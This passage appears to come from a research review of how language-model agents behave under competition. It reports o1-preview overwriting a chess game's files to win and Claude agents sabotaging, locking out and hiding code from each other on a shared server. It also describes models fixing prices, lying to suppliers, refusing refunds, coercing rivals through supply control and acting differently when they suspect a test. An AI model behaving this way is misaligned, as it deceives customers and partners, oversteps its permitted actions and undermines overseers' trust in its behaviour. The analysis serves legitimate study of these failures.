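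The agents' goal was to get papers accepted, and nobody told them to beat anyone. But places were limited, so each acceptance came at another author's expense. In some games, ten of the agents were split into two alliances of five and could also give their allies' papers the top score. The researchers told these agents to maximise either the whole alliance's acceptances or only their own. The table shows how often agents took an opportunity to mark down a rival's paper when each author could submit up to three papers per round.

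| Agents | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in games without alliances | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| Outside the alliances | 11.8% | 13.2% |
| Alliance members, joint goal | 75.2% | 30.0% |
| Outside the alliances, when members count only their own papers | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Alliance members, own papers only | 39.4% | 26.3% |

A joint goal makes sabotage more worthwhile. When a reviewer pushes an accepted paper out, another paper takes its place, but the reviewer can't choose which one. If 100 rejected papers are equally likely to move up and two of them are the reviewer's, the reviewer has a 2% chance of benefiting. If five reviewers with two such papers each form an alliance, the chance that the alliance benefits is 10%, while the risk of an audit stays the same. Konrad's argument that many rivals dilute the benefit of sabotage is therefore weaker when some of those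 rivals are allies.

The joint goal explains only part of the gap between members and other reviewers. When members counted only their own papers, 44% of the gap remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. A program that calculated the best choice under that same goal showed no such gap, sabotaging 14% of the time as a member and 17% as an outsider. Li and colleagues see the remaining gap as in-group bias, which earlier studies had also found in language models.

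Alternatively, the members may never have fully adopted the narrower goal. Even when told to count only their own papers, they gave their allies' papers the top score about 95% of the time. Each of these scores risked an audit and could help the reviewer only if the ally returned the favour. Members could also see which papers their allies had submitted, so the alliance changed what they knew as well as whom they favoured.

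The models also responded weakly to a change in the incentive to sabotage. Under a second rule, authors with higher past scores could submit more papers, so marking down a rival also reduced the rival's future submissions. In a larger simulation with agents that calculated their best choice, this rule raised sabotage from 10% to 61%. In games without alliances, it raised DeepSeek's rate from 12% to 20% and lowered Qwen's from 14% to 10%. The incentives a goal created were thus a poor guide to how much these two models would sabotage, even though each prompt stated the rules and payoffs.

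### Cheating against a chess engine

In early 2025, Palisade Research told several language models to win at chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The models entered their moves through a command line, which also gave them access to the game's files. According to Fortune (2025), many of them cheated by using Stockfish to choose their own moves or by overwriting the game's scripts.

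*More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat at chess in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%, over hundreds of trials each. None of the other models tested, which included o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to cheat without hints from the researchers. In one game that it was losing, o1-preview reasoned that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces, and its opponent resigned.

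Cheating is a gamble one would expect from an agent that is trying to maximise its chance of winning and is far behind, as a language model playing Stockfish honestly almost always is. But the same behaviour could come from a misunderstanding. Palisade asked the models to win and told them how to submit moves, but did not expressly forbid anything else. Critics argue that a model could reasonably take this as a computer puzzle, since a weak player that must beat a much stronger one presumably has to find a way other than normal play. Defenders reply that the study set out to demonstrate exactly this failure, in which a model follows the wording of an instruction in a way its author didn't intend.

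Both sides could be right, since a model that harmlessly misreads a chess task might misread a more serious one in the same way. The disagreement matters more for explaining the cheating. If the word "win" caused it, models told to play as well as they can should cheat much less often, but the wording should make little difference if the models simply used whatever the computer allowed. The reported rates can't settle this because they come from models that Palisade told to win. Those models are also almost two years old now, and newer ones might cheat more or less often.

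### Training on what an audience prefers

A developer can make a model more competitive by training it on whatever has won before, without telling it to win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages for real candidates and social media posts about news stories, under instructions to stay truthful.

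For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message the majority chose, a method called rejection fine-tuning. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments.

In the paper's headline figures, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. A 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. However, the sales and election figures combine gains and harms from different training runs. The table shows some runs separately. Each gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained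 version exceeded 50%.

| Task | Model and training | Gain | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% to 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% to 4.79% |
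| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% to 5.53% |

The 14% increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about three or four more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's disinformation rose much more, from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's disinformation on social media fell with training, although its engagement rose. Across all the tasks, harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure.

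El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic details instead of short biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again, by 19% and 18% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%, so some of the harms depend on the audience.

The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, neither the simulated customers nor these participants could discover that a claim was false. Real buyers could find out after receiving the product, and might be less forgiving.

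The experiment can't show that competition caused the harm, because it compares trained models with untrained ones. In training, both messages came from the same model, and no rival tried to outdo it. Choosing the better of two answers is also a common way to train models to be helpful. The false claims may therefore have come from rewarding the model for persuading an audience that couldn't check the facts. To test this, one could train another copy on pitches that meet a fixed standard of persuasiveness when judged one at a time. If its false claims increased just as much, competition would not explain the increase.

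### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bid for contracts against a competitor. Each bidder had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timetable, and the client could see only what the bidders told it. After a session, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers call this self-evolution, although they measured the result after only one revision by each model. GPT-4o played the client and, separately, an auditor that could see the private profiles and identified false claims.

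Six models took part. In the version that neither permitted nor prohibited deception, the results were as follows.

| Model | Bids won, before and after | Communication classed as deceptive, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% to 44% | 52% to 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% to 20% | 40% to 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 44% to 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 64% to 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 36% to 48% |
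| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 54% to 70% |

The models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before the revision and in 90% to 98% after it. The average number of false claims per session rose from about 3.3 to 3.7, while the average share of bids won rose from about 6% to 37%. The small increase in lying is unlikely to explain the large increase in success. The revised bidders may have lied more skilfully, as Ying and colleagues believe, or they may have written better bids. Explicit permission to deceive had made the original bidders more deceptive without helping them win much more often. GPT-5, for instance, won 8% of bids with permission and 6% without.

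The researchers also told some bidders to revise their instructions towards honesty and others towards deception. Gemini won every bid after revising towards honesty, but these revisions didn't always make bidders honest. A smaller share of Gemini's and Kimi's communication was deceptive afterwards, yet they made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after a revision without guidance.

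When the researchers tried the revised strategies in nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen both won all nine contracts with deception-guided strategies, while Qwen won six with an honesty-guided one. A difference of three contracts is weak evidence for the claim that deception, unlike honesty, is a general skill. A single revision also can't establish the paper's claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy.

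All the bidders wanted the client to select them, so the study can't separate the effect of that goal from the effect of secrecy. A useful comparison would keep the profiles private but tell some bidders to describe accurately to the client what they can do.

### Eliminating the lowest-ranked agent

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulated world in which a language model's survival depended on its rank. Six copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B were split into two teams, each with a building project. They could gather materials, deliver them to the project, send messages, steal or attack. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent that had delivered the least, so only two of the six could survive all 40 turns.

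In this contest, reducing a rival's deliveries can help an agent as much as increasing its own. The researchers kept the eliminations and changed the rules the agents received.

| Rules given to the agents | Aggressive actions | Average completion of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and protect yourself | 33.6% | 26% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0% | 30% |
| Rules written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.6% | 51% |
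| Rules found by automated search | 0% | 91% |

The difference between 33.6% and 0% mostly shows that the agents followed instructions. The first set of rules required them to attack or steal whenever possible, and no agent survived to the end. The second set prohibited them from harming anyone.

The rules that Claude wrote are more informative, because they put survival first and allowed attacks and theft when survival required them. Even so, only 0.6% of the agents' actions were aggressive. The agents may have been reluctant to do harm, or they may have judged that aggression wouldn't help, since attacks succeeded only 25% of the time and thefts 40%. Kumar and colleagues didn't test agents that were told to avoid elimination but given no guidance about harming others, which would show more directly how trying to avoid last place affects a model's behavior.

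The automated search tried different rules and kept those that scored best on productivity, survival and lack of conflict. The best set required agents to deliver materials immediately, keep their deliveries above the elimination threshold and fight only if attacked. Agents following these rules competed for rank by working harder, without aggression. Because the search penalised conflict, this result shows that peaceful competition was possible in this world, but not that agents would choose it themselves.

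### The same games with different goals

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave copies of Kimi K2 different goals in the same game. The copies wrote programs to play against each other, and before each match they could read the program their opponent had used in the last one. The researchers told some copies to maximise their own score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped.

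These instructions changed how the programs worked. The programs written for deception most often tried to exploit a weakness in the opponent's program, and only they regularly included moves designed to mislead. The cooperative ones concentrated on defence. But the deceptive programs didn't score much higher than their opponents.

All three goals concern the model's own score, so none of them is relative. The prisoner's dilemma, one of the games, shows why adding a relative goal would matter. Two players who cooperate earn 3 points each per round, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Over ten rounds, steady cooperation gives each player 30 points and steady defection gives each 10. A player that wants a high score prefers the first result, but one that cares only about its lead is indifferent, because both results are ties. Constant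 defection also guarantees that it never finishes behind. A model that understood the game and wanted to beat its opponent should therefore defect far more often than one that wanted points.

None of the experiments described here cleanly compares an instruction to win with an instruction to complete the same task. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's second game would suit this comparison. Two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses two points whenever its opponent takes a coin of its colour. An experimenter could tell one group of models to score ten points, another to score as many as possible and a third to finish ahead, without mentioning removal or permission to deceive. If the argument about rivals is right, models told to score ten points will stop once they have them, while those told to finish ahead will keep collecting and will take the opponent's coins even when they have no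 other use for them.

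## Escalation among language models that were not told to win

Language models sometimes sabotage each other without being told to win. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes copies of the same model fighting over a server because their tasks were incompatible.

### Three versions of one software task

Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine, each in a different new programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested. It had seen similar behaviour in real use.

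All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and disguised their own code so the others wouldn't remove it.

Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended in passivity, when all but one agent gave up, or in a truce. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

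The 98% figure measures how the conflicts ended, so it includes some truces that followed a lockout. In some runs, an agent using Mythos 5 or its predecessor Mythos Preview first won by force, then reversed its actions and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster.

Each agent had an absolute goal, but only one version could replace the original, so at most one agent could succeed, as in a contest. An agent that cared only about its own task therefore had as much reason to obstruct the other two as an agent that wanted to beat them. Giving each agent its own copy of the program would remove that reason for an agent that cared only about its own task, but not for one that wanted to be the only one to succeed.

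The truces suggest that the agents had goals beyond their tasks. In many of them, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead agreed to compare the versions' performance and keep the best one. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and the losers accepted the result.

Suppose continued fighting would leave no working version 40% of the time, and otherwise each of the three agents would be equally likely to win. Each agent then has a 20% chance of winning if they fight and a 33% chance if they hold a fair performance test. An agent that cared only about its task would agree to the test, but if it lost, it would go back to fighting, because a 20% chance is better than none. The losers' concession is therefore better evidence than their agreement to the test that they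 cared about more than their task.

A shortage can also cause escalation when the agents' tasks are compatible. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, about one in 20,500. If such a system picks requests at random, it is a Tullock contest with r = 1. Sending requests took the agents almost no effort, so they had little reason to stop.

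### What price-fixing reveals about goals

Agents with absolute goals also sabotage each other, so price-fixing is better evidence of what agents want. Suppose two sellers pay $1.50 for each drink they stock. Every day, 100 customers buy from whichever seller is cheaper, splitting equally if the prices match.

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | First seller's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
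| Both charge $2.15 | $32.50 | $32.50 | $0 |
| Both charge $1.51 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| First charges $2.14, second $2.15 | $64 | $0 | $64 |

A seller that wants to maximize its profit much prefers a price agreement to a price war, but one that wants only the largest lead over its rival is indifferent, because both leave the sellers tied. Both kinds of seller gain by undercutting a partner that keeps its price at $2.15, so a broken agreement is consistent with either goal. An agreement that lasts suggests that the sellers care about their own profit.

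There are two exceptions. A seller that wants a lead might propose a minimum price so that it can undercut anyone who accepts. A seller that wants to finish first and is already ahead might want stable prices, because they make it less likely that a rival will overtake it.

Anthropic tested pricing directly with groups of three to eight agents that all bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". That would be a good reason for an agent that wants profit to avoid a price war, but not for one that cares only about its lead over its rivals.

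Without communicating directly, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic regards this as collusion too. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, since sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they were competing hard. A price that stays well above cost is better evidence.

Anthropic thinks collusion comes easily to similar agents because they tend to make the same decisions. But similarity can also lead them all to stop cooperating at once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced their total reward.

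### Cooperation in a production game

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In one version, two identical firms produce x and y units, and the first earns x(15 − x − y). The table shows what each firm would do if both had the same goal.

| Goal of both firms | Each produces | Each earns |
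|---|---|---|
| Largest combined profit | 3.75 | 28.1 |
| Largest own profit, at the Nash equilibrium | 5 | 25 |
| Largest lead over the other firm | 7.5 | 0 |

A firm that wants the largest lead does best by producing 7.5 units, whatever its rival does. This lowers the price for both firms, and if both do it, neither makes any profit.

Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro moved in the opposite direction. Each started by producing 5 units. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75, without communicating directly.

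The researchers then made one agent's opponent increase its output to 5.625, the most profitable response to 3.75. The agent raised its own output to 5, slightly above its most profitable response of 4.69. The extra output reduced its own profit by about 0.1 and its opponent's by about 1.8. When the opponent cut its output to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75, although it could have earned more that round by producing 6.25. This pattern suggests that the agent was punishing its opponent to restore cooperation rather than out of spite.

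Cooperation weakened towards the end. In the ninth round one agent increased its output to 4.5, and in the last round an agent chose whatever would earn it the most. Yao and colleagues find that fairness was central to the agents' written reasoning, but their willingness to abandon cooperation at the end also fits a goal of earning profit for themselves over the whole game, and fits it much better than a goal of beating rivals.

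The clearest evidence against a relative goal comes from the other game, in which agents bid for shares of a resource. With two agents, it is a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize of 2, so at the Nash equilibrium each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. One agent reduced its bid to 0.1 while its opponent bid 0.2, so it earned 0.57 and its opponent earned 1.13. An agent that wanted to out-earn its opponent would have raised its bid, but this one stayed at 0.1, reasoning that it was still better off than at the start.

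However, the prompt for this game explained that lower bids help everyone, advised the agents to signal cooperation with a low bid and told them to punish exploitation. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit settled at the Nash equilibrium, and agents told to maximise their total profit but not given this advice changed their behaviour very slowly. Cooperation also broke down when agents could see only the sum of everyone's actions, or when one valued the product much more than the other.

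### Vending machines in a shared market

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has the longest record of language models competing in a simulated market. *Vending-Bench 2*, its single-player test, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. In the prompt, Andon Labs tells the model to maximise its profit and bank balance, and that it will be "judged solely" on its final balance. This is an absolute goal with no upper limit.

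In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. Andon Labs says each model is scored individually, so the Arena seems at first to test models with a goal of making money but no instruction to beat anyone.

At least one version of the Arena prompt went further. *Andon Labs*, a web page summarising Anthropic's published report on Mythos Preview, quotes a prompt telling models that they are competing and that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating". The rest would be shut down. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) likewise describes the mission in the July 2026 games as making more money than the other models. The Arena therefore combines a profit goal with rivalry and, in at least that version, a threat of removal, much like the Hunger Game Debate.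 This makes its results weaker evidence about absolute goals than those of Anthropic's pricing game.

In the July games, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

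Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the same story. Opus 5 accused GPT-5.6 Sol of manipulation but said it would not report its rival, because the conduct was competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the price of $2.14, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine or disqualification, but management never intervened.

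GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour fits the exception in which an agent proposes a price agreement so that it can undercut its partners, but it also fits a seller that saw a way to make more money. Even the request for disqualification doesn't show which explanation is right, because removing a competitor from the same street would bring the seller more customers.

TechRepublic reports that across all the July games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These totals don't show how readily each model breaks a truce, because a model that agrees to more truces has more to break. Opus 5 broke the most truces but didn't win. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol won even though it paid customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 over six games.

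TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 had an average balance of $11,182 in competition, but that figure comes from the single-player test, where the model had no rivals to undercut or betray.

### Making a competitor dependent

Some models tried to gain control over their rivals. An early version of Mythos Preview made a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock, then threatened to cut off supplies unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 planned something similar, writing that it saw a chance to profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship". Futurism reports that an earlier Claude model steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, denied doing so months later in the simulation, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

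This is power-seeking in the ordinary sense, because control of a rival's supplies helps with many goals. A seller might do it only for profit, without wanting to beat the rival. It can earn a markup on the stock and then keep the rival from undercutting it. Even without that second step, the rival will probably charge more because its costs are higher. Salop and Scheffman's dominant firm also harmed its competitors for profit.

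### Changes between models

Andon Labs' reports on successive models show large changes in how they treated rivals:

| Model | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Yes | Lied about refunds and used control of supplies to dictate prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Yes, but less often | Threatened price wars against sellers that broke agreements |
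| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Started every price agreement in five games | Lied to a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Proposed or joined agreements in all six games | Invented rival quotes and ignored refund requests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | None | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 warned one seller that it and a partner had much deeper reserves, so the seller would run out of money first in a price war. Such threats show how resources can help an agent against a rival without being spent. An agent that wants profit has reason to enforce an agreement this way. But Opus 4.8 was also describing itself as the stronger side, and an agent that is ahead may want stable prices to protect its lead.

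Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of its emails proposed coordination. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. GPT-5.5 never accepted a price agreement.

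The latest change, from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, was the sharpest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games among those three models, in which none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. It faced different opponents than Opus 5 had, but its repeated refusals suggest that the model itself had changed. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

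Deception continued after collusion ended. When Opus 5.5 was playing alone, it told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another solo run, it quoted discounts that its supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched them. Opus 5.5 had no rival in either run, so the profit goal alone gave it a reason to lie.

The models' motives are hard to infer because they often suspect that the market isn't real. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the newer Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was a test question. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it finished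 12th.

Such suspicions could make a model behave better or worse than it would in a real business. Opus 4.8 once declined to fix prices because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks it generally refused out of fear of the consequences. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused on ethical grounds. A model that refuses only because it expects a penalty might collude when it doesn't expect one.

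### What an instruction to win might add

Incompatible tasks, scarce capacity and a desire for profit can each make agents escalate, so testing the effect of an instruction to win requires a comparison group that faces the same conflict without that instruction. The instruction might make sabotage more frequent or more severe. It might also lead agents to cause harm that an absolute goal would give them no reason to cause, such as damaging a rival that serves entirely different customers.

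Researchers could test this in the Arena by giving each of three groups of models one of the kinds of instruction suggested for the coin-collecting game: earn $5,000, earn as much as possible, or finish with more money than anyone else. Every group would have the same machines, opponents and information, and no model would be threatened with shutdown. They would then repeat all three versions with the machines in separate cities, so that the models no longer competed for customers or supplies but could still pay to disrupt each other's deliveries.

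| Instruction | Reason to disrupt a rival on the same street | Reason to disrupt a rival in another city |
|---|---|---|
| Earn $5,000 | Until the money is secure | None |
| Earn as much as possible | As long as it brings in enough extra sales | None |
| Finish with the most money | As long as the rival could still win | As long as the rival could still win |

If models told to finish first disrupted distant rivals and the others didn't, the relative goal would be the most likely cause. If all three groups behaved alike, the models would probably be responding to the setting or to habits from training more than to the goal in their instructions.

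Four to six games per group would be too few. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 4 in 12 and 9 in 12, the researchers would need roughly 22 games under each of the six conditions. With three models in each game, the experiment would take 396 simulated years and cost about $41,000, based on the $104 cost of a single-player year with GPT-6 Sol.
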